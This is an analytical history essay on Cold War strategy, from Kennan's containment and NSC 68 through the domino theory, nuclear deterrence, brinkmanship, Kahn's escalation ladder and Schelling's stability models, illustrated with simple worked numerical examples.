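Historians disagree about whether to believe Kennan's later account of what he meant by containment. Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, went through Kennan's papers from 1944 to 1947 and doubted it. In September 1946 Kennan had spoken of containing the Russians "both militarily and politically". In January 1947 he told a business audience that the policy required air superiority, a monopoly of atomic weapons and a mobile task force for limited wars. That December he suggested considering American combat troops for Greece. Wright found no direct evidence that Kennan had the five regions in mind when he wrote the article. Rojansky and Kimmage, in *George F. Kennan, Containment, and the West's Current Russia Problem*, are more sympathetic. They describe his intended strategy as primarily non-military, relying on Soviet weaknesses and the West's ability to solve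 its own problems.

Some of Wright's own evidence supports the milder reading. Kennan objected to the open-ended promise in a draft of Truman's speech, opposed aid of any kind to Turkey in that discussion, and told students the same month that the United States could not manage China's problems. In May 1947 he called the contest a political war fought mainly by political means. It seems clear that he counted on American military superiority and would have used force in some places, so "political containment" leaves out an important military element. But holding superior forces in reserve is different from garrisoning an entire frontier, and the record does not show that he wanted to do the latter. In private he was already narrowing the list of places, but the public could read only his published article, which still had "every point" in it.

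### NSC 68 and the pressure points

By January 1950 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and communists had won the civil war in China. Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the planning staff, led the review, which produced *NSC 68*. The paper kept much of Kennan's vocabulary and made the military part of containment explicit. It argued that the Kremlin's forward drive would become a weakness if it met a superior "counterpressure", and that containment without superior military strength was "a policy of bluff".

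NSC 68 also argued that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere", citing the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. It conceded that the West had lost little in material terms, because Moscow already had the use of the country's resources, but held that the loss in "the intangible scale of values" was worse. The phrase kept the metaphor of a balance but gave weight to intangible losses as well as material ones. If every defeat carries a large intangible weight, no country is too small to defend, and a policy based on the overall balance of power becomes as expensive as one of resisting Soviet pressure at every point.

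NSC 68's military argument was more concrete. At several "pressure points" the West had too few troops to resist a limited attack, so the United States would have to choose between giving way and starting a global atomic war. The threat of atomic war would become less believable as the Soviet arsenal grew, and NSC 68 expected it to grow from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954. NSC 68 recognised that the West was far richer. But the Soviet Union was spending 13.8 per cent of its output on defence and the United States only 6 to 7 per cent, and unused factories could not stop an immediate attack. This is a strong argument for having more forces ready, and it does not depend on thinking of the Soviet Union as a liquid. But it does not establish which places those forces should defend. For that, NSC 68 relied on the claim that all defeats are connected.

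The language of NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper, was chosen partly to persuade. *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994), a collection of the documents with commentary, quotes the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who wanted a paper that would "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze said at the time that the drafters were looking for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", although he later rejected Acheson's view that the paper was as much advocacy as strategy. It did not win approval at once. The secretary of defence was committed to a budget of no more than $13.5 billion, and in April 1950 Truman sent the paper back to ask what its proposals would cost. North Korea invaded the South in June, and by the end of the year Truman had endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion. The invasion probably did more than the paper's metaphors to change his mind.

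### Falling dominoes

In the spring of 1954, France was losing its war against the communist-led Viet Minh in Indochina. On 7 April, a reporter asked President Eisenhower why the region mattered. His answer, printed in *President Eisenhower Explains the Domino Theory, 1954*, began with the region's raw materials and the people who might pass under a dictatorship. He then described a row of dominoes in which, once someone knocks over the first, it is a "certainty" that the last will go over very quickly. He named Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia as places that might follow Indochina.

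Kennan had expressed the idea before the image was in use. In March 1947 he told students at the National War College that if the Near East fell under Soviet political influence, Italy, France, Spain and Portugal might go communist and Britain might turn isolationist. He was worried about morale in these western European countries, none of which bordered Turkey.

A falling domino knocks over the next one with no further push from the hand that started it, whereas water that fills a hollow leaves the next barrier as strong as before. In the domino metaphor, a small country at the head of the row can therefore matter more than a large one at the end.

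How much it matters depends on the links between the dominoes. Give each of Eisenhower's five places a value of 10, and suppose that each falls with probability p if the one before it has fallen, and otherwise stands. The expected cost of losing Indochina is then

10 × (1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴).

If p is 0.8, the expected loss is about 34, and if p is 0.2, it is about 12.5. A president who believes the first figure could reasonably give up nearly three times as much to save Indochina as one who believes the second, although both place the same value on Indochina itself. Even if p is 0.8, the chance that the last place falls is about 41 per cent. Its fall is a "certainty", as Eisenhower put it, only if p is 1 at every link.

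Eisenhower did not act as though the countries of Southeast Asia would fall like dominoes. On 29 April he told reporters that the United States would not go to war without Congress and, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that it had to steer between an unacceptable complete collapse of the region's defences and an unattainable, fully satisfactory settlement. The French garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered in May, and in July the Geneva conference left the northern half of Vietnam to the communists, but Thailand and Burma did not become communist.

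### Do the neighbours fall?

For one country's fall to bring down the next, as in the domino metaphor, some mechanism must connect them. The winners might use captured territory as a base for attacking the next country. Frightened neighbours might bandwagon, making terms with the winning side. Or Soviet leaders might conclude from an American retreat that the United States would not fight elsewhere either.

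*Dominoes and bandwagons* (Jervis and Snyder 1991) collects studies of these beliefs, including studies of whether Soviet leaders inferred a lack of resolve from American retreats. In it, Stephen Walt examined the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that these countries usually balanced against a threatening state instead of joining it. Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders and experts said after victories in the Third World and found little sign that they expected the United States to abandon its main allies. If Walt and Hopf are right, the links between the places that mattered most to Washington were weak. But Deborah Larson argued in her chapter that rulers who are insecure at home may join a strong neighbour to stay in power, and several South-East Asian governments were new and insecure in 1954.

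Later events in Southeast Asia tested the domino theory. In 1975 communists took South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, but Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Burma did not follow. Within four years communist states were fighting one another, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia and China invaded Vietnam. The three countries that fell had all been part of French Indochina, and North Vietnamese troops had already been fighting in all of them. This supports the idea that an army can spread a war across a border, but counts against the idea that neighbours give up out of fear.

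Defenders of the theory, among them Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, replied that the American war had given the other countries time. This argument has some merit, because the governments that survived in 1975 were stronger than they had been in 1954. For the same reason, the events of 1975 don't show what would have happened if all of Vietnam had fallen twenty years earlier. But if the outcome depends on how well each country is governed, Eisenhower was wrong to treat it as certain.

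The political scientist Randall Schweller thought that Walt had made bandwagoning look rarer than it is by treating it only as surrender to a threat. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (2018), an essay first published in 1994, he argued that states also join a winner to share the gains. Would-be conquerors have counted on this. Napoleon said that his power would fail without new victories, and Hitler expected a series of victories to make world domination "practically certain". Italy joined Hitler's war in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten and Italy seemed likely to gain territory. The governments of Thailand and Indonesia could expect no comparable gain from a communist victory in Vietnam, and their own communists were among those most likely to benefit from one.

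## From balance to deterrence, 1945 to 1966

People who argued over containment disagreed about where to use American strength, but hardly any of them doubted that more strength was better than less. The image of scales supports that view, because scales respond to every added weight. Nuclear weapons fit this image less well, because a country has only so many cities, and once its enemy can destroy all of them, another thousand bombs add little to the threat.

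Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, was among the first to work out the consequences, in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). The essay was part of *The Absolute Weapon*, a book that he and four colleagues published within a year of Hiroshima. In another chapter, he supposed that 2,000 bombs would be enough for either side to wreck the other's economy. He thought it would then matter little if one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000.

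The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few days later would have gained nothing worth the loss. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that armed forces had until then existed to win wars, but that "from now on" their "chief purpose must be to avert them."

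*Coexistence and Ideology*, a 1958 essay in *Partisan Review*, explained why people had begun to speak of a "balance of terror". People had judged the old balance of power by comparing the resources each side could mobilise for a war that might be long. That comparison became pointless once a few dozen hydrogen bombs could kill tens of millions of people, perhaps in hours. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave another reason why the metaphor of a balance no longer fitted: "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." One army can stop another, as a weight in one pan of a pair of scales holds up the other pan. But if Moscow and Washington can each burn the other's cities, this makes neither country's cities safer, except to the extent that fear restrains both governments.

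### What would be left after an attack

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would depend mainly on its power to retaliate, at places of its own choosing. Newspapers called the policy "massive retaliation". William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, replied later that year in *The Requirements of Deterrence*. He argued that deterrence required an opponent to believe that the United States could carry out its threat, that the damage would outweigh the gain, and that the United States was willing to act. The last belief was the hardest to create, because Soviet leaders had just watched the United States fight for three years in Korea without using an atomic bomb, and their own bombers would soon be able to reach American cities. Kaufmann therefore wanted forces that could fight another limited war.

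His argument exposes a weakness in the simple rule that deterrence holds when p × C > G, where p is the probability of retaliation, C is its cost to the attacker, and G is the attacker's gain. The rule treats p and C as independent, so a larger C can make up for a smaller p. But when both sides have nuclear weapons, more destructive retaliation also invites a more destructive reply, so p may fall as C rises.

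In his 1958 RAND paper, Wohlstetter challenged a different assumption, that the weapons would survive until they were needed. He thought nearly everyone held it, and that they usually expressed it through Oppenheimer's comparison of the two powers to scorpions in a bottle. Unlike a scorpion, which can sting back before it dies, a bomber destroyed on its runway cannot retaliate. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans only ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, a Russian attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber had its own base and a very strong shelter, the chance of a given one surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

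Brodie had considered the problem. He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many large reservations, with its bombs stored underground. It would have its own communications and a commander who could act if Washington had been destroyed. But he thought it unlikely that any aggressor could count on destroying the whole force in one attack.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that country B has 1,000 missiles in silos, that one attacking warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8, and that 100 warheads landing on the attacker are enough to deter it. Each missile carries one warhead, and we assume for now that every surviving missile reaches its target.

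| Attack on B's silos | Silo missiles left | Left if B also has 100 missiles at sea |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per silo | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 300 |
| Two warheads per silo | 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 | 140 |

The silos alone are enough to deter the smaller attack. Against the larger one, B owns ten times as many missiles as it needs and still fails to deter because, as Wohlstetter argued, a large arsenal does not guarantee a safe retaliatory force. Submarines at sea do provide such a force, and the attacker could then quadruple its arsenal without escaping retaliation. This supports Brodie's argument that superior numbers do not help an attacker whose opponent can safely retaliate.

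B could also try digging more silos. Only one silo in 25 survives two warheads, so B would need another 1,500 to gain the 60 surviving missiles it lacks. If the attacker could then afford three warheads for each of the 2,500 silos, only 20 missiles would survive. Whether B would lose this race depends on the relative cost of adding forces and destroying them. Wohlstetter estimated that a bomber squadron with its tankers cost half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing some $16 million might destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

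A year earlier Burns (1957), in *From Balance to Deterrence*, had been more confident that deterrence would last, because he expected missiles to be bad at hitting other missiles. If each missile has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying a launching site, the probability that a hundred will all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Burns at first assumed that a hundred missiles were certain to destroy it, and his colleague W. A. O'N. Waugh corrected the calculation. In Waugh's example, an aggressor fires 50,000 missiles, 100 at each site, and still suffers about 116 hits in return. To reduce that to three, it would have to fire about 230,000. Much of the disagreement between Burns and Wohlstetter about how long deterrence would last thus came from their different expectations of missile accuracy.

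The attacker has to guess that accuracy too. If the true chance of destroying a silo in the table is 0.68 rather than 0.8, two warheads per silo leave 102 missiles, enough to deter. No government has ever fired 2,000 warheads at once, so an attacker's planners could not be sure which figure was right. This gives some support to Brodie, who held that the attacker's prediction mattered more than the actual result. Wohlstetter warned against relying on this uncertainty. An aggressor could study its victim's weaknesses for years and choose when to attack, and American ignorance of Soviet missiles would not make Soviet planners less certain of them.

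Survival was only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might be sheltered. Submarines were likely to survive but hard to send orders to, because the attacker could jam long-distance radio or destroy the headquarters sending the order. If only 70 per cent of B's 140 surviving missiles clear the later hurdles, 98 warheads land and B falls just short again.

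Some readers drew conclusions from Wohlstetter's argument that he had not intended. When *Air Force* magazine presented the RAND paper in February 1959, its editors agreed that the force left after an attack was what mattered, but they concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had written that it was a basic confusion to treat deterrence as a matter of matching or exceeding the enemy's striking force. He gave the example of the Thor and Jupiter missiles, then on their way to bases in Europe. They would be so close to the Soviet Union that they would probably not survive an attack, yet they could do great damage in a surprise attack of their own. Although they seemed to answer Soviet rockets, they were therefore more likely to provoke a war than to deter one.

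Protecting the force could also create dangers, because having more bombers on alert meant more chances of an accident or a false alarm. Wohlstetter approved of the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a definite order to continue. If the rule had been to continue unless recalled, one broken radio during a false alarm could have started a war.

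### Assured destruction

The figure of 100 warheads in the table is a guess about how much destruction would deter an adversary. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Its leaders might accept a smaller loss if they thought the alternative was defeat. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, questioned whether the power to kill, say, ten million Russians would be enough to deter the Soviet Union.

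Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, needed an official standard for deciding how many missiles to buy. In 1965 he told Congress that after absorbing a Soviet attack the United States should still be able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. He called this capability "assured destruction". Estimates that his department published in 1968 show why he did not require more. Four hundred one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy 76 per cent of its industry and kill 30 per cent of its people. Doubling the number to 800 would raise industrial destruction only to 77 per cent, though deaths would rise to 39 per cent of the population.

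Donald Brennan, an analyst who preferred to build missile defences, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Two governments can be in this condition whether or not either has adopted it as a policy, and American war plans continued to include a great many military targets.

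### The game of chicken

A retaliatory force that can survive an attack gives each side a reason not to start an all-out war. It does not determine which side gives way when both want the same thing, as they did in West Berlin, the Western-held part of a city deep inside communist East Germany.

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared such crises to a game that he attributed to reckless American youths. Two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a straight road. The one who swerves first is "chicken", and if neither swerves, both die. Russell meant the comparison as a condemnation of Dulles's "brinkmanship", the practice of pushing a dispute to the edge of war so that the other side backs down. The youths at least risked only their own lives. Strategists took the game over as a model, usually with payoffs in this order, where 4 is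 best and 1 is worst:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the two worst results have traded places, so a collision is worse than swerving while the other driver goes straight. Neither driver has a move that is best whatever the other does. A wants to drive on if B will swerve, and to swerve if B will drive on. The game has two equilibria in which the drivers choose definite moves, one won by A and one by B, so each tries to convince the other that they will not swerve. Kahn, another RAND strategist, described a driver who wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. He added that this driver is in trouble if the other is not looking or has done the same.

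However bad the crash would be, a driver may still be tempted to drive on. Suppose that a driver scores 10 for winning, −10 for giving way, −1,000 for a collision and 0 if both swerve. Driving on is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also drive on is below 1 per cent. A government known for prudence therefore invites challenges, so one that wants to avoid them has some reason to look reckless.

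The game of chicken reduces a crisis to one choice that both sides make at the same moment. Real crises last for days or weeks, and governments can watch each other, send messages and choose responses between backing down and going to war. The drivers also know exactly where they will collide, whereas nobody knew at what point a confrontation over Berlin would lead to war.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

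Western troops could not have held Berlin against a Soviet attack, and starting a nuclear war over it would have been suicidal. *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an Arms Control Wonk essay by Schelling's former student Joshua Pollack, calls it only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence was entirely about this problem. The question was how Washington could make a believable threat to do something it would plainly regret.

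In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something that might lead to war, rather than promising to start one, and can truthfully say that "even I can't be altogether sure" what will follow. The danger may come from an accident, a third party, or faults in how governments make decisions.

Schelling illustrated this with two climbers roped together near a cliff. In History News Network's retelling, *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, one climber wants a concession from the other. A threat to jump is not believable, since both would die. But a climber can move a little nearer the edge, where the ground is loose, and the other has to share the risk. Schelling insisted that the brink was a curved slope, with no sharp edge where a climber could stand safely and look down. The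 slope gets steeper further out, and anyone on it may slip.

Numbers show how a small risk can work where a large threat fails. Suppose that two states are in a dispute over a city. Each would gain 10 by getting its way and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Giving way would cost the challenger 10 and the defender 50, because the city is the defender's to lose. If holding out carries a risk r of war, it is worth

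10(1 − r) − 1,000r.

The challenger will hold out as long as r is below about 2 per cent, and the defender as long as it is below about 6 per cent. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war from the defender, because war would be far worse for it than losing the city. But the defender can credibly create a 4 per cent risk of war, and at that level the challenger does better to back down, so the side that cares more wins even if it has fewer weapons.

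That result depends on each side knowing the other's limit. If each thinks the other will stop first, both may go further down the slope than either intended. Nobody in a crisis can measure the risk precisely enough to put it at 4 per cent, either.

In a 1962 article on nuclear strategy in Europe, Schelling applied the idea to the short-range nuclear weapons that NATO kept near the front. According to Arms Control Wonk, he thought they were useful less for winning a land battle than for making it more likely that a Soviet invasion would turn first into a local nuclear exchange and then into a general one. He also helped run crisis games for the Pentagon between September 1961 and October 1963, and recalled that the first four all dealt with Berlin.

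Schelling's model of brinkmanship as a slippery slope assumes that a war can begin without anybody deciding to begin it. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, an international security forum, draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who warned that many conclusions about nuclear weapons depend on this belief. The standard example was the July crisis of 1914, but Trachtenberg studied it closely and doubted that Europe's leaders had lost control of events. If he is right, the model has lost its best historical case, though its logic still holds because nuclear forces can fail in ways that the armies of 1914 could not. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) count lapses of self-control as well as accidents among the sources of risk. A frightened or furious leader may do what a calm one would never have chosen, and engineers cannot measure or repair that risk.

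### Kahn's ladder

Kahn preferred to think of a crisis as a ladder. *On Escalation* (1965) sets out 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Limited use of nuclear weapons begins well below the middle, and general use begins about halfway up. Six thresholds, such as the first real use of nuclear weapons and the first attacks on cities, divide the rungs into groups.

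The ladder is a model of bargaining in which each side can outdo the other's last step, match it or stop. Bargaining strength at each rung depends on which side would do better there and which has more to fear from the next one. Kahn called a marked advantage over some stretch of the ladder "escalation dominance". If the Soviet Union would win a conventional war in Germany but the United States would win one fought with small nuclear weapons, Moscow has reason not to start a conventional war, provided it believes that Washington would use those weapons. If Moscow would win on both rungs, Washington has to threaten to move to a higher one. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that a state needs an advantage at every level where the enemy might choose to fight.

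Kahn had a fair reason for wanting so many rungs. Around 1960 he had objected that a balance of terror alone would permit an "unlimited number of Munichs", a reference to the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A government whose only choices are surrender and the destruction of the world will usually surrender. Intermediate options give it a chance to resist and give both sides places to stop.

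His critics thought that the image made stopping look too easy. A person on a ladder decides when to climb, can see the next rung and can go back down. But in the 1950s, people who spoke of "escalation" often pictured an escalator, which carries its passengers up whether they walk or not. Wohlstetter had already doubted, in the RAND paper, that a limited nuclear war had any natural stopping points. It would move too fast, local commanders would need authority to fire, and a side facing sudden defeat might act in desperation. He thought a few sharp breaks were needed between one level of war and the next. The Korean War suggested that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons could be such a break, but no war has tested the ones above it.

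The ladder also works only if both sides recognize the same rungs. An American general might regard a nuclear strike on a single air base as a small, careful step, while Soviet officers, with their radar and telephone lines failing, might take it for the start of the main attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis later objected to escalation dominance on similar grounds. He argued that an advantage on one rung is worth little if both sides expect the fighting to get out of hand, because the outcome then depends once again on who will run the greater risk.

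### Two balances at once

Burns and others believed that nuclear deterrence had replaced the balance of power with a different system. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, that the old system remained, with a new one on top of it. States still made alliances and raised armies, but some also had nuclear forces, which followed different rules. The two systems could be separated in theory, but in practice they had mixed.

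The nuclear balance is in equilibrium when neither side can strike first without suffering unbearable retaliation, even if their forces differ greatly in size. It depends less on alliances than the old balance did, and more on what each side believes about the other's willingness to act. Armies still have to hold ground, however, and more divisions still help.

Snyder asked how the nuclear and conventional balances affected each other. If both sides know that neither would gain by a nuclear first strike, each may feel freer to start a conventional war, because the other is unlikely to answer with nuclear weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Suppose a state could gain 10 by seizing a border district and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. On average, it would gain by seizing the district if the chance of nuclear war were below about 1 percent.

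| Chance that the border war turns nuclear | Expected nuclear loss | Does seizing the district pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 | No |
| 0.5 per cent | 5 | Yes |

Making the nuclear forces safer has made the border war worth fighting. It has also raised the overall risk of nuclear war from zero to 0.5 per cent, because no one attacked before.

Brodie had foreseen part of this in 1946. He thought that the bomb might deter attacks on great powers yet encourage blackmail against weak ones, just as the horror of modern war had helped Hitler make his early gains. But he could not see why a fear of retaliation strong enough to stop both sides from using the bomb in a war would not also stop the war from breaking out. Schelling's slope gives this doubt some support, since a conventional war between nuclear powers puts both of them on it. The paradox therefore holds only to the extent that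 the two governments are confident that a small war will stay small.

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested the idea on new data about nuclear arsenals. On several measures, a more stable nuclear balance went with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. The theory needed this kind of test, but few pairs of rivals have had nuclear weapons at the same time, so the result must depend heavily on a handful of disputes. A later model of brinkmanship, described in an abstract on the Rising Powers Initiative's site, refines the prediction. In this model, a challenger that uses more military power also raises the risk of nuclear war. Where that risk rises steeply, challengers hold back, so large conflicts become rarer and small ones more common. A stable nuclear balance should therefore bring fewer minor probes and more serious fighting,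 which differs somewhat from the usual reading of the paradox.

Snyder wrote when NATO had the weaker army. Pollack argues that NATO is now the stronger side, and that Russia, like Pakistan facing India and North Korea facing South Korea and the United States, has reason to threaten early nuclear use. He also warns against building a general theory on NATO's situation in about 1961. China has faced no such land threat and has put its effort into conventional forces.

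### Did game theory make strategy?

In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that game theory favored attack over deterrence, even though its payoff tables became closely associated with nuclear strategy. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, regarded the American-Soviet confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma in which the uncooperative move was to attack, and he concluded that the United States should attack at once. Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war, but both rejected an unprovoked attack. In Field's account, deterrence prevailed because people did not behave like the selfish calculators of the theory. He finds little evidence that Schelling influenced policy in the 1950s, and notes that Schelling himself conceded in 1960 that nobody could deduce the principles of such conflicts without observing how people act.

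Von Neumann's conclusion needs strong assumptions. An attack is the best move whatever the enemy does only if it is likely to destroy the enemy's forces, or if the survivors will see no point in retaliating. Submarines remove the first condition because they could survive the attack. The second is harder to dismiss, since retaliation would not restore the destroyed cities. But the attacker would have to be almost certain that its victim would reason this way, because even a small chance of retaliation deters when the losses would be so great. A purely selfish government could therefore still decide not to attack. Game theory was compatible with deterrence, though Field is right that it did not require it.

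In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) gives game theory far more influence and far more blame. She argues that Schelling undermined his own defence of mutual assured destruction by modelling the nuclear confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma. If retaliation after a failed threat serves no purpose, a strictly rational government would not retaliate, so the threat is empty. The alternative was to plan to fight a nuclear war and come off better than the enemy, which critics labelled NUTS, for "nuclear utilization targeting selection". In January 1974 President Nixon signed a directive calling for limited nuclear options. In 1980 President Carter, who had come to office hoping for disarmament, approved plans for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months.

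It is hard to show that game theory produced either directive. Amadae traces the change in thinking among Carter's advisers to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defence, and disputes the historian Brian Auten's view that they changed their minds as they learned more about Soviet power. But a doctrine can share its logic with a payoff table without having come from one. Wohlstetter's paper, among the most influential of the period, analyses blast pressures, fuel ranges and costs, and contains no payoff table. The limited options arose from doubt that any president would destroy a whole society over a small attack. Kaufmann had raised the same doubt against Dulles in 1954. He had reached it by thinking about Korea, and he went on to advise Schlesinger and Carter's secretary of defence, Harold Brown.

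## How stability entered nuclear strategy, 1958 to 1961

Most writers on deterrence in the mid-1950s worried about an enemy who might weigh the consequences and decide to attack. In a 1958 paper, Schelling considered a different danger, a war that neither government wanted but that each might start because it feared the other was about to attack. The word "stability" became common in writing on nuclear strategy soon after the paper circulated.

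### Bombers on alert

The effort to protect American bombers created a danger that the Soviets would mistake a response to a false alarm for an attack. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of the stability idea, begins with a 1956 report in which Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues argued that the best way to protect the bombers was to get them airborne within minutes of an alarm. By late 1957 General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, was putting up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. Crews would also take off on false alarms, and the fail-safe procedure would then turn them back. When Power explained the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Dulles asked whether the Soviets could tell such a flight from a real attack.

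The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, put the same question to journalists that month. He had read a news agency report that American bombers had taken off because radar operators mistook meteorites and birds for aircraft. If Soviet bombers took off in reply, he said, the two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other side had started a war.

Schelling, who taught economics at Yale, was then on leave in London. His paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Two business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off with the firm's money are in the same position. Schelling wanted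 to know whether a temptation too small to make anybody attack could grow through repeated rounds of suspicion until it was large enough, and whether this could happen to people who reasoned correctly.

### A game with only two outcomes

His first idea was to list the probabilities: that the enemy wants to attack, that the enemy thinks we want to, that the enemy thinks we think so, and onwards. This led nowhere, because each item on the list was a separate guess. He therefore gave each side a single figure that both sides knew, the probability that it would attack even though it ought not to, whether through madness, a mistake or an accident. These were his payoffs, with side A's result first:

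| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both players, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, so both would hold back if neither ever erred. Suppose, however, that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. If both mean to hold back, the gains and losses from one-sided accidents cancel out, and the result is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to each. Deliberately attacking a player who means to hold back is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both still hold back. If the chance of error is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

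In general, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and the enemy's chance of attacking in error is p, holding back is better as long as

p < 1 − h.

In Schelling's example the limit is a 50 per cent chance of error. When each player's chance is 49 per cent, neither attacks on purpose, and neither has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. If just one player's chance is 51 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and attacks too. The same limit applies when the players take turns. If a player has a 5 per cent chance of error on each of 13 turns, the chance of at least one error is 49 per cent and nobody attacks. With 14 turns it is 51 per cent, and whoever moves first attacks at once.

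The game did yield some practical advice. If surprise attacks worked only half the time, they would be worth 0.25 in this example, and the limit would rise to 0.75. A government might therefore gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their firm's vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him.

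Schelling had set out to explain how fear might gradually make war more likely, but in the game either both sides attacked on purpose or the original chances of error stayed the same. The players were making decisions, and a decision does not become slightly more probable with each sign of alarm. He saw that fear would spiral if the householder and the burglar shot from nervousness, since each would grow more nervous on seeing that the other was nervous. He wanted a theory about reasoning, however, and that explanation would have made it a theory about physiology.

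### Two warning systems

A radar warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. With the same equipment, a commander can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If he launches the bombers on weaker evidence, the enemy is less likely to catch them on the ground, but he is more likely to start a war in response to a false alarm.

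A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has good reason to make its warning system more sensitive. This raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The other government then faces a greater danger and has good reason to make its own system more sensitive, so the risk of war grows even though neither government has decided to attack.

In the version that Schelling worked out most fully, each side observes the other's current attack probability and the reliability of its warning system, treats them as fixed, and chooses the best setting for its own system. We can call the amount by which one side's attack probability rises, for each unit of increase in the other's, its response slope. Schelling's condition for a stable equilibrium was that

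(A's slope) × (B's slope) < 1.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who studied arms races, had used a similar condition.

Schelling gave no numerical example of this model, so the figures below are only illustrative. Suppose each side's probability of attacking is 0.02 plus a slope times the other side's probability. The last column shows what happens if something, such as a new radar that is quicker to report an attack, permanently raises A's 0.02 to 0.03.

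| Slope on each side | Equilibrium probability for each side | Total rise in A's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | about 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | about 0.053 |
| 1.1 | no stable equilibrium | keeps growing |

With slopes of 0.5, A's extra 0.01 leads B to add 0.005. A responds by adding 0.0025, B adds 0.00125, and the additions soon become too small to matter. With slopes of 0.9, B adds 0.009 and A responds with 0.0081, so the additions continue for much longer and the probabilities end much higher. With slopes of 1.1, B adds 0.011, A responds with 0.0121, and each later response is larger still. Both probabilities climb until they reach certainty or the straight lines no longer describe how the two sides behave.

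Because stability depends on the product of the two slopes, a calm government can offset a jumpy one. If A's slope is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the system settles with A at 0.20 and B at 0.12.

A stable equilibrium can still carry a high risk of attack. If each side has a 0.20 probability of attacking by mistake, and the two mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one side attacks is 36 per cent. With slopes of 0.5 it is about 8 per cent. The stability condition guarantees that the probabilities settle, but not that they settle at a tolerable level. Wilson solved Schelling's equations for one arbitrary set of values to draw the graph that Schelling had described but left out. In that example the system is stable even though neither side's probability of mistaken attack can fall below 0.4. Schelling also left time out of the model, although a 4 per cent chance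 of war over a weekend is a much greater danger than the same chance over a decade.

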